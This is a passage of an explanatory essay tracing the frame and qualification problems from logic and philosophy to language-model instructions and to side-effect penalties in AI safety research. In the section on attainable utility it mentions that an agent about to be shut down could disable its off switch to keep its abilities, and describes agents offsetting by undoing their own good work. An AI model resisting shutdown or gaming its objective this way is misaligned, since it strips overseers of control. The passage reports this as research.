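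General rules of this kind are called state constraints. In *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, McIlraith (1997) combined them with a description of actions to address the frame, ramification and qualification problems together, though only for theories of a restricted form. She notes that a state constraint can both create indirect effects and add preconditions to an action. In Ginsberg and Smith's example of a robot arm with an obstacle in its way, a constraint could do either.

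Logicians treated preconditions the same way as effects. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object isn't heavy, and the robot is next to it. "If and only if" makes the author's list of conditions complete. This lets the robot make plans, but the axiom is wrong if someone has glued the object to the floor. The author could add "and nothing else is abnormal", as McCarthy did for birds, but would then have to minimize abnormality again.

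This leaves the qualification problem further from a solution than the frame problem. Reiter's method derives all the facts about persistence from a short list of causes. No comparable method derives all the exceptions to a rule from a short list, so his axioms, like everyone else's, don't cover an unforeseen exception such as a potato in the tailpipe.

### Leaving memory alone

A program can also make facts persist by leaving them alone. STRIPS, an early planning program, kept a database of facts about the world. Each action added some facts and deleted others, and the rest stayed in the database. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* calls this the "sleeping dog" strategy.

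Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000 for proving that computer programs are correct, turns a similar idea into a rule of proof. Its basic statement is `{P} C {Q}`, which means that if P is true before program C runs, then Q is true when it finishes. The frame rule is:

```
from    {P} C {Q}
infer   {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

R is any fact about some other part of the computer's memory. The star means that P and R are true of parts that don't overlap. Suppose C writes the number 5 into memory cell x, which held 1, while cell y holds 7. We only need to prove that C changes x from 1 to 5. The frame rule then lets us conclude that y still holds 7, and that a million other cells also keep their values.

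With an ordinary "and" in place of the star, the inference would be unsafe because the names x and y might refer to the same cell, and then putting 5 in x would also put 5 in y. The rule also requires that C touch only the memory that P describes, plus any new memory it allocates, and that it not reassign any variable that R mentions.

Reiter's axiom derives persistence from a complete list of causes, while the frame rule derives it from a boundary on where a program can write. With a boundary, nobody needs to know everything that might change y, but this doesn't help with a program that can write anywhere.

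### "Add diversity" as an axiom

Reiter's form also applies beyond robots, and using it on the diversity instruction helps show where the difficulty lies. The following axiom is an illustration that neither Google nor the logicians proposed.

We can treat giving the model an instruction as the action and the model's habits as the fluents. The relevant habit is whether the model varies the people it shows for a given type of request.

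```
The model varies people for request type t after action a if and only if
    a is adding the diversity instruction,
        and t leaves open who the people are,
    or the model already varied people for t,
        and a is not removing the diversity instruction
```

Suppose the model at first doesn't vary the people in its pictures for any type of request, and the company then adds the diversity instruction. A request for a doctor leaves open who the doctor is, so the model now varies people there. A request for a white veterinarian specifies race, and the historical record settles who the delegates of 1787 were, so the model handles both requests as before. A question about a tax form involves no pictures of people, so nothing changes there either. The model's other habits, such as how long its answers are, have their own successor state axioms. The diversity instruction doesn't appear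 in those axioms, so those habits persist too, without anyone having to specify that the instruction leaves tax questions and answer length unchanged.

The axiom provides persistence automatically, but someone still has to write the correct condition. If the condition is "t asks for people" instead of "t leaves open who the people are", the axiom validly implies that the model varies the delegates, which is the mistake Google made.

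Adding "and t mentions no historical event" would cover the delegates but not a request for the current members of a famous band. It would also wrongly exempt a crowd watching the first moon landing on television, which could include almost anyone. The original wording avoids these errors only because it leaves the whole question to whoever applies it. Solving the frame problem does almost nothing to prevent a qualification failure like Gemini's.

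State constraints make that label less certain. A set of pictures of the delegates can't be both varied in this way and historically accurate. If a badly written condition makes the model vary the delegates, the pictures become inaccurate, even though nobody listed that among the instruction's effects. This indirect effect is a ramification. But the same constraint could instead have blocked the instruction for this type of request, in which case accuracy would have been an unwritten precondition. Google wanted the second result and got the first. The constraint is compatible with either, so "qualification" and "ramification" may sometimes describe the same failure, depending on which side of the conflict someone treats as fixed.

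### What carries over to a model

The axiom about diversity describes how somebody wants a model to behave, not the model itself. The model contains no list of the causes of each of its habits. Developers never wrote one, and they couldn't write one by inspecting the model.

The model also has no separate regions for separate kinds of request. Fine-tuning typically adjusts numbers that the model also uses to answer everything else. In separation logic, this would be like a program writing to memory that every other program reads. The condition for the frame rule fails, so although answers about tax forms may well be the same as before, someone has to check. Developers can penalize a model during training for drifting from its earlier answers, which acts a little like inertia but doesn't guarantee that those answers stay the same.

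A real boundary is possible with prompts. Suppose a company's software decides, before the model receives a request, whether to attach the diversity instruction. When the software leaves it out, the model receives exactly the same text as if the instruction didn't exist, so the instruction can't affect its behavior on those requests. This guarantee is as strong as the frame rule's. However, the software still needs a condition for attaching the instruction, and that condition is as hard to write as before. If the company instead puts the instruction in every prompt, the boundary is gone, and the model has to infer when the instruction applies.

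Another mismatch, probably a smaller one, is that Reiter requires actions to have deterministic effects, such as a vase breaking, whereas a trained model may mention goblins in only some answers. Someone could write axioms about the rate of such mentions, but nobody can state in advance how much training will raise it.

Explanation closure carries over to AI models better than the other solutions, though as a test rather than a guarantee. A change without a listed cause is a contradiction in logic, but in an audit of a model it is evidence that the list is incomplete. If OpenAI's Nerdy reward could affect only answers under the Nerdy prompt, and nothing else was encouraging mentions of goblins, they shouldn't have become more common elsewhere. They did, so at least one of those beliefs was wrong. To run this kind of test, somebody has to write down beforehand what the training is supposed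 to affect, and also measure behavior it shouldn't affect.

### Obligations and language models

Logicians are still extending Reiter's method. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) applies it to obligations, with the aim of supporting software that reasons about legal contracts. Paying a fine, for instance, should change the status of that fine without changing the person's other contracts.

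In their main example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to have it locked again. Locking it ends that obligation and creates a new one to notify the manager, which lasts until someone does so. Formally, something is obligatory in a situation if it is true in every alternative situation that counts as acceptable from there. A fluent represents which alternatives are acceptable, and the main result is a successor state axiom for that fluent. Under this axiom, an obligation persists through every action that doesn't fulfill it. For example, walking over to the door doesn't remove the obligation to lock it.

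An obligation is probably the closest thing in this literature to a standing instruction. Kalala and colleagues use inertia to keep the obligation itself in force, whereas limiting the scope of an instruction requires inertia in all the behavior that the instruction isn't about. The coffee drinker's stored preference should have persisted, as it did, but it was applied too broadly at the market counter.

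The obligations in the door example also end when someone fulfills them, whereas an instruction to leave emojis out of emails to the boss keeps applying. The framework doesn't cover violated obligations, which Kalala and colleagues leave for later work. They give definitions and proofs, though they omit some for lack of space, and they don't test the framework on a working system.

Wu and Liu instead use the classical problems to label the mistakes of language models. They read wrong answers that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024, gave to puzzles about actions, and grouped the common errors. They don't report how many errors fell into each group, so their study can't show which of the three problems is most serious.

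Wu and Liu's ramification label fits its errors well. After a block was moved from the top of another block to the table, a model would correctly describe the moved block as clear but leave out that the one underneath was now clear too. Their frame problem label fits less well. It covers cases where the state of an unrelated object changed in the model's account, as the term suggests, but also cases where an object that the action did affect stayed the same. The second kind of error is nearly the reverse of the first, because the model's account left too much unchanged.

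The qualification errors match the classical problem least well. Models overlooked that an action's preconditions were already satisfied, or made up extra ones, which GPT-4o-mini did especially often. But the prompt listed every action's preconditions, so these errors look more like failures to follow the text. Wu and Liu also found errors in which a model misread the starting state, but didn't assign them to any of the classical problems.

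Their remedy of writing out every object's state after each step had mixed results on a harder set of puzzles with up to 19 actions. GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the full state rose from 74 to 95 percent on puzzles about crates and trucks. It fell from 80 to 53 percent on puzzles about visiting connected locations, though those two percentages could come from as few as 15 questions. Wu and Liu also found mislabeled answers in this set and corrected the ones they noticed. The starting description in the location puzzles lists every connection between neighboring places. These connections never change, but Wu and Liu suspect that accuracy fell because the model had to extract and carry forward so much text.

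## The wider frame problem: deciding what is relevant

Reiter's method needs someone who already knows what each action affects. In the 1980s several philosophers asked how a person or a machine could come to know that, and they kept the name "frame problem" for this new question. An agent knows many things, and it has to find the few that matter to its task quickly enough to act on them. A model told to show a range of people similarly has to work out what is relevant to each request for a picture. The philosophers' question is therefore arguably a better match for Gemini's failure than the logicians' was.

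### Three robots and a bomb

In his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett tells a story about three robots. Each learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon with the battery out of the room before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

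Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels on the wagon.

The designers build the last robot, R2D1, to label implications as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers yell at it to act, it replies that it is busy putting thousands of irrelevant implications on a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

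Dennett traces R1's mistake to the assumption, used in STRIPS, that nothing changes except what the description of the action mentions. R1D1 gives up that assumption and has to consider everything. R2D1 may label every implication correctly, but it has to consider each one first, so the labels save no time. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky making a similar point about logic. Adding axioms can only permit more conclusions, so a system given axioms about relevance still derives all the useless theorems, along with "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" without having to look through it all first.

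More knowledge wouldn't have saved the robots. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the correct probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.7864 probability that the wheels will make an audible noise and a 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others. An agent could have all the right beliefs and still fail to use the one it needed, so Dennett denied that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which is the problem of how experience can justify beliefs about the future.

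Today's AI models rarely fail the way R1D1 and R2D1 do, by running out of time while listing facts. Gemini's failure was more like R1's. Its language model could presumably have described the Founding Fathers accurately if asked, but that knowledge didn't affect the pictures.

### Anything might matter

Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty was more fundamental than bad robot design. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he distinguished mental processes that can use only a limited stock of information, which he called encapsulated, from those that can use anything a person knows. For example, you blink when a friend jabs a finger toward your eye, even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you learn they are equal.

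Fodor described thinking and problem-solving, by contrast, as "paradigmatically unencapsulated". He compared them to scientific discovery, where evidence may come from a field that seemed unrelated to the question. If any belief may bear on any other, nobody can determine what is relevant by looking only at the task.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. Programmers could write a separate rule for each purpose, but the robot would then have to recognize which purpose applied, and any fact might be relevant to that too. The robot can't tell when it has finished updating every belief its action affected, which Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when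 to stop thinking", and until it has finished, it can't safely assume that everything else stayed the same.

Instructions are open-ended in the same way, because whether one applies can depend on facts it doesn't mention. Whether "show a range of people" applies to a picture of the 1787 delegates depends on American history. For a picture of "the whole team", it may depend on a message from twenty minutes earlier in which the user described all five members. For a picture of a choir in a particular village, it depends on who lives there.

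### Fridgeons

Fodor also attacked the assumption of inertia with a made-up property. A particle is a "fridgeon" at a given moment if and only if Fodor's fridge is switched on at that moment. Switching the fridge on or off therefore changes whether every particle in the universe is a fridgeon.

The usual justification for inertia is that most actions leave most things unchanged. But if being a fridgeon counts as a property, switching on the fridge changes an astronomical number of things. The problem is that nothing in the logic excludes such properties, even though one short axiom can describe the effect on fridgeons. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the argument to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that applies to green things before some future date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support predicting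 that emeralds will be green after that date and predicting that they will be blue.

In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) reply that nothing further follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon. But if you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and you can draw further conclusions from those. Sperber and Wilson argue that people favor concepts with many useful consequences, and that such concepts usually come with some theory of causes. They admit that a concept can have many consequences and still be useless, as in astrology, but they think evolution mostly favored theories that are roughly true.

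Ordinary categories cause a milder form of the fridgeon problem when people evaluate AI models. Suppose a tester sorts requests into ten kinds, one of which is emails to the boss. After the user bans emojis from those emails, the model behaves differently on one kind of request out of ten. Another tester, at a company that sells email software, might divide emails to the boss into 90 kinds, such as apologies and requests for leave, and keep the other nine kinds as they were. Under that sorting, the same model behaves differently on 90 kinds out of 99. Both ways of sorting are reasonable, so "change as little as possible" isn't a definite request until someone decides what counts as one change.

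Testers could avoid categories by measuring how much the model's answers changed, on average, over a large sample of requests. But the result would then depend on which requests are in the sample. If half of them ask for emails to the boss, the instruction will seem to have had a very large effect.

Whether a change counts as a "ramification" also depends on the words used to describe it. OpenAI's models came to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons. That is several changes if we count each creature separately, or one if the property is whimsy. Calling it a ramification assumes that whimsy is a real trait of the models and not just a convenient word for a list of animals. By Sperber and Wilson's standard, whimsy is worth treating as a trait only if other things follow from it, which is a reason to count the models' jokes as well as their mentions of goblins.

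Goodman's puzzle applies more directly to training examples. Suppose every short answer in a training set responds to a question about Python. These examples fit "be brief about Python", "be brief about programming" and "be brief when the question is technical" equally well. The trainer had one of these rules in mind, but the examples alone give a model no basis for favoring it over the others.

### Changing the subject

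Sperber and Wilson quote Patrick Hayes, who set out the original problem with McCarthy, as saying that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1998) reports in *Frame Problem* that Hayes and Drew McDermott both protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original one. Lormand largely agrees, and he also distinguishes the philosophers' questions from one another. Dennett asked how to ignore what is obviously irrelevant to one's goals, Fodor asked how to keep out concepts like "fridgeon", and John Haugeland asked how to keep track of important side effects without constantly checking for them.

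Dennett had partly conceded the point in advance. He apologized to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term, and he called the broad version "the whole pudding", a phrase he got from Hayes. He defended the broad use by arguing that a solution to the narrow problem might only move the real difficulty elsewhere. The diversity axiom seems to be an example. Reiter's form handled everything except the condition "t leaves open who the people are", and whether t meets that condition is a question about relevance.

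Hayes was probably right about the name, and this weakens the comparison between the frame problem and instructions. If Gemini failed because something in the system misjudged relevance, then it didn't fail because of the logicians' frame problem, and their solutions wouldn't have helped. The philosophers' question may still be a good one. Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, grant that it only slightly resembles the logicians' problem but call it interesting and well defined.

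### Parallel specialists and skilled agents

Fodor concluded that the kind of computation cognitive scientists had in mind probably couldn't explain higher thought, because nobody could search through everything they believe to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Shanahan and Baars think this confuses being able to use any belief with having to examine every belief. In a well-organized store, finding one item among a billion takes only about 30 comparisons, and doubling the store adds one more. Shanahan and Baars accept that a relevant fact might be a remote consequence of other beliefs, with nothing about those beliefs to suggest it, but people often miss such facts too.

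They also call the design of Dennett's robot absurd, because it takes up irrelevant implications one at a time. Their alternative is the global workspace, from Baars's theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialist processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts what it receives to all the specialists. If Dennett's robot worked this way, a process that deals with danger might respond to the plan of pulling the wagon by bringing up the bomb, while a process that deals with wall colors would not respond. No central process would have to go through the irrelevant facts and reject them.

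This explains how a mind could avoid R2D1's paralysis, but it doesn't fully explain why the bomb should win the competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar difficulty about fast searching. A search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but somebody first has to realize that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

Sperber and Wilson argue that mental processes compete for resources based on their expected benefit relative to effort. A line of thought gets more resources while it keeps changing what you believe and loses them when it yields nothing. They acknowledge that this cuts off some valuable thoughts too early, but they don't think people do any better. In their example, you choose osso buco for a dinner for Granny because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specializes in it, but you forget that she once said you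 can't find good veal any more. They consider it normal and reasonable to use only some of the relevant evidence, and they think Fodor's problem arises because he demanded all of it. A model that sometimes misjudges an instruction's scope may therefore be no worse than a sensible person, although it can repeat the same misjudgment for millions of users.

Hubert Dreyfus rejected the question. He pointed out that if we recognize a context by picking out its relevant features, and their relevance depends on a wider context, then we have to recognize that wider context in the same way, and so on without end. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes Dreyfus as blaming the frame problem partly on the assumption that intelligent behavior works through internal representations of the world. On Dreyfus's view, skilled people don't start with neutral facts and then look for the ones that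 matter. An experienced driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes without having to rule out the ball's color as irrelevant.

Dreyfus argued that in unfamiliar situations, people draw on their background familiarity with how things behave, which lets them step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he didn't explain how they do this.

Today's models resemble Dreyfus's skilled agents in one respect, since they learn what matters from many past examples rather than from written rules. Dreyfus might well have rejected the comparison. He complained that even robots built without a stored picture of the world responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, and not to changes in what those features meant. The behavior of OpenAI's models also suggests that this kind of skill isn't enough to judge relevance. Through rewards and examples, they learned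 to mention goblins, and they did so fluently in answers where goblins didn't belong.

### Why a list of exceptions runs out

Dennett quotes at length McCarthy's story about a man given a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The man suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. You say that there is no bridge, so he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. You rule that out, and he brings up a sea monster.

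Most people need none of these clarifications because they recognize what sort of puzzle it is. Following "show a range of people" takes a similar kind of recognition. An exception for historical figures wouldn't suit a poster for a school play about the 1787 convention, because the poster should show the students in the cast. It also wouldn't suit a user who wants the delegates reimagined as people from all over the world, and it wouldn't cover a user who wants a portrait of her four sisters. Each case depends on a different kind of fact, which the person writing the list of exceptions has to think of beforehand.

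Dennett describes such repairs as a bet on which situations will come up. He was discussing systems that store a stereotype of each common situation, such as Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts". These did well when events matched the stereotype or a variation the designer had anticipated. Otherwise, they behaved like insects repeating a routine that no longer served any purpose. Fodor dismissed such devices as "jumped-up habits".

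A list of exceptions may still work in practice. An image generator receives some requests far more often than others, so a few dozen exceptions might cover nearly all of the embarrassing ones. But nobody can check the list against requests they haven't imagined. The alternative is an open-ended clause, like the one about relevance in OpenAI's goblin ban. Dennett observes that people say "other things being equal" to avoid specifying which other things they mean.

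### Asking a model what matters

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the philosophers' version into a test. The prompt makes the model a city guide and lists ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, and the mimosas are in bloom. A user wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path near the café has closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum afterward. The museum trip makes the late trains relevant, which they weren't for the walk to the library.

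Oka ran this prompt, without any worked examples, five times on each of 12 models, one of them in two versions. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 60 on six criteria, including how well they selected relevant information and adapted to the update. The four commercial models averaged between 41.0 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 53.6 (OpenAI's o3). The open models were much smaller, with under four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and averaged between 0 and 28.0. Oka concludes that certain commercial models are beginning to have a substantial ability to answer the problem. All four commercial models are now well behind the best models, so their scores are weak evidence of what is currently possible.

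The scoring is the weakest part of the study. GPT-4o was the only judge and also one of the models tested, and it ranked its own answers second, at 47.0. Oka replaced the models' names with numbers, but that doesn't stop a judge from preferring its own style. No humans scored the answers or took the test for comparison. Three of the open models, Phi 3 and the two versions of TinyLlama, each repeated exactly the same answer in all five trials, so their perfectly consistent scores reflect a single answer each. Oka also limited the length of the open models' answers but not the commercial ones'. The prompt didn't give any locations in relation to the library, so GPT-4o had no correct route to compare the answers with.

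A larger problem for the comparison with instructions is that Oka's prompt gives the model a short list of candidates and the question of which are relevant. A high score therefore shows that a model can judge relevance when asked, but not that it would consider relevance unprompted while doing something else. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon, and it might well have picked out the bomb if someone had given it ten facts about the room and asked which of them affected the plan. It blew up because nothing prompted it to consider that question.

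Dennett suggested a more demanding standard. A robot that makes midnight snacks should be "surprised" to find that someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. In a version of Oka's test based on this idea, the user would ask only for directions to the library, and the unsafe building would appear in passing in a long description of the neighborhood. The model would pass if its route avoided the building, whether or not it could explain why.

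The same distinction applies to instructions. A model might correctly answer "no" when asked whether a request for diverse people covers the delegates of 1787, but still vary the delegates when asked to draw them. Claude Opus 5 did something similar with the coffee drinker when it picked the right drink from a list but recommended the wrong plan in its own words. Experiments with instructions given in words have since measured how often models recognize an instruction's limits but fail to follow them.

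## Side-effect research: penalizing unrequested change

Dennett's first robot blew up because it hadn't worked out that the bomb would come along with the wagon. A robot can also predict damage correctly and cause it anyway, if its goal doesn't penalize the damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described how easily a designer can write such a goal. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock over the vase, because that is quicker than going around it.

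An objective that mentions one feature of the world implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the robot will do major damage to them if that helps its task even slightly. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might then short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. The list of penalties would resemble the logicians' list of frame axioms. Amodei and colleagues mention this connection only in a footnote: "Intuitively, this seems related to the frame problem".

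Later researchers were more confident. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) called the two problems related without explaining how. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) described side-effect avoidance as "a version of the 'frame problem'", because each action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalize all the bad ones. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explained the connection most fully, by comparing the things a robot shouldn't do along the way, which a reward tends to leave out, to the facts that an action leaves unchanged.

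AI researchers working on side effects drew the comparison with the frame problem themselves. They took the description of the problem from logic, but not solutions such as successor state axioms or circumscription.

Side-effect researchers treat inertia as a preference, whereas logicians treat it as an assumption about the world, which leads to false predictions when it is mistaken. The robot with the box may correctly predict that the vase will break, but it has no preference for leaving the vase alone. Researchers try to give it a general preference for leaving things as they are, without mentioning vases.

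### Reward minus a penalty

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes an ordinary reward for the task and subtracts a penalty for change:

```
score for a step  =  task reward  −  λ × deviation from a baseline
```

The baseline is the state of the world that the actual state is compared with, the deviation is how far apart the two are, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to the penalty.

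Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the balance with an omelette. An agent has to break eggs to make one, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. Suppose, with invented figures, that the omelette is worth 50 points, walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, and breaking either eggs or a vase is penalized 5 points. The agent then breaks the eggs and walks around the vase, although nobody listed eggs as permitted or vases as forbidden. A strict ban on irreversible changes would have ruled out the omelette.

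### What to compare with

The obvious baseline is the world's starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this approach very naive because the agent would also resist change from every other source, including other agents.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departing from the starting state scores better by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

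The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen. However, this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which the researchers call offsetting. In another of their gridworlds, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and each episode lasts 20 steps.

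The penalties in this example are invented. Suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2, and loses 2 points for every step at which the vase's place or condition differs from what it would have been had the agent never acted. Without the agent, the vase would be in pieces by step 6. If the agent leaves the rescued vase on the floor, it loses 38 points over the 19 steps from step 2 to step 20. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks at step 6, everything from then on is as it would have been without the agent, so the agent loses only 8 points, for steps 2 to 5.

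| What the agent does | Score with the inaction baseline | Score with the stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues the vase and leaves it alone | 50 − 38 = 12 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the baseline in the last column, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at only that step. The agent gets a single 2-point penalty for rescuing the vase. It gets no further penalty for leaving the vase alone afterward, but it gets another 2-point penalty for putting the vase back, because by then the vase would have stayed whole if the agent had done nothing.

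Stepwise inaction, on its own, can miss delayed effects. Putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage at first, and by the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. To catch such effects, the researchers simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing after its action, and compare that with what would follow if it had done nothing instead of acting. This penalizes the agent for what logicians call the ramifications of its action.

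Doing nothing isn't always a sensible standard. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent carrying a heavy box would do something drastic if it stopped. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it when compared with that outcome. Comparing with "keep following the road" would fix this case, but the right default would differ for every task.

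Offsetting loosely resembles the gun that unloads itself. In both cases, minimizing total change allows a result nobody wanted, and someone also has to decide how to count changes over time.

Both inaction baselines also require predicting what would happen if the agent did not act. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of each gridworld to make this prediction. The penalty therefore relies on something like a solution to the logicians' problem, because penalizing a disturbance requires knowing what would have persisted without it.

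### How to measure the difference

Unreachability measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in that state, falls a little with each step needed to return, and is 0 if the agent can never return. The penalty is 1 minus reachability. Any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

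Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, covers all the other states the world could be in, and averages how much harder they have become to reach:

```
deviation  =  average over all states s of
              max( reachability of s from the baseline
                   − reachability of s from the current state,  0 )
```

They use a third gridworld to show why this matters. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. Pushing the box down clears the shortest path but wedges it permanently in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer, but the agent can later push it back from the right. The agent would then end up on the other side of the box, so neither push is fully reversible, and unreachability gives both the maximum penalty.

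In their test, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step subtracts 1. The other figures here are invented. Suppose the short path, which pushes the box into the corner, takes 5 steps, and the long path, which pushes it right, takes 7. Suppose also that λ is 10 and the penalty applies once. With unreachability, both pushes receive the full penalty, so the corner scores 50 − 5 − 10 = 35 and the right scores 50 − 7 − 10 = 33, and the agent pushes the box into the corner. Relative reachability also takes into account how many states become unreachable. If 60 of 100 possible states become unreachable when the box is in the corner, but only 5 when it is on the right, the deviations are 0.60 and 0.05. The corner then scores 50 − 5 − 6 = 39 and the right scores 50 − 7 − 0.5 = 42.5, so the agent takes the longer path.

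Attainable utility, from *Conservative Agency*, replaces "which states can the agent still reach?" with "how well could the agent still do at other goals?" The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Q_i(s, a) is the future reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The formula is:

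```
penalty(s, a)  =  sum over i of  | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing) |

score(s, a)    =  R(s, a)  −  λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)
```

R is the reward for the actual task, and the scale is usually the sum of the Q_i values for doing nothing. Dividing by this sum expresses the penalty as a fraction of the total value the agent could otherwise have achieved.

Breaking a vase lowers the attainable score on every goal that involves vases, so the agent avoids breaking it even if nobody wrote a goal about keeping the vase intact. Turner and colleagues found that the auxiliary goals could be random. They argue that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve many others. If most goals were unrelated, a designer would need an enormous number of random ones to find one that protected the vase, but five were enough in their gridworld.

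The method is also sensitive to λ. In their gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can't collect any more reward on the auxiliary goals. The penalty then equals the scale, and by the formula the score for finishing the task is 1 − λ. At their usual setting of λ = 0.67, that score is 0.33. If λ is above 1, the score is negative, so the agent never finishes the task.

The attainable utility penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because an agent about to be shut down could keep its abilities by disabling the off switch. That is a gain compared with being off, so a penalty for losses alone would allow it. However, a more capable agent might be better at whatever people want next, and Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can impede an agent from making changes people would welcome.

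None of these measures completely avoids the problem Fodor illustrated with fridgeons. Amodei and colleagues observed that a designer's representation of the world could determine whether a spinning fan counts as unchanging or constantly changing. Attainable utility depends less on a list of features, but someone still has to choose how to generate the auxiliary goals, and this choice turned out to matter.

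### Results in simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tried nearly every combination of baseline and measure in their gridworlds, training each agent for 10,000 episodes. They scored behavior on a scale where 0 is the bad behavior and 1 is ideal. In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agents took the dish away. Both measures had nearly perfect scores with the other two baselines. In the vase world, the usual form of relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agents put the vase back. It did well with stepwise inaction. In the box world, unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines.

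An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the bad behavior there came from the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues chose λ separately for each penalty in each world, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best score. The score included the true preferences that the agent couldn't observe, so a designer who doesn't know what the agent might break couldn't tune λ this way.

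Turner and colleagues' five gridworlds had similar hazards, including a person who paces back and forth, a pallet on its way to someone, and an off switch. The full version of attainable utility got the best outcome in all five gridworlds, while every version with one design choice changed failed in at least one. The version that used the starting state as its baseline stopped the pallet, and the version that used inaction as its baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

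These worlds had dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The paper concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Half a year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did so with attainable utility. Their agents earned points for creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones, but changes to fragile patterns of green cells did not affect their points. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end differed from how they would have looked without the agent.

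| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easy version | 28 percent | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 percent | About the same |
| Create gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63 percent | Lower |
| Create gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39 percent | 11 percent higher |

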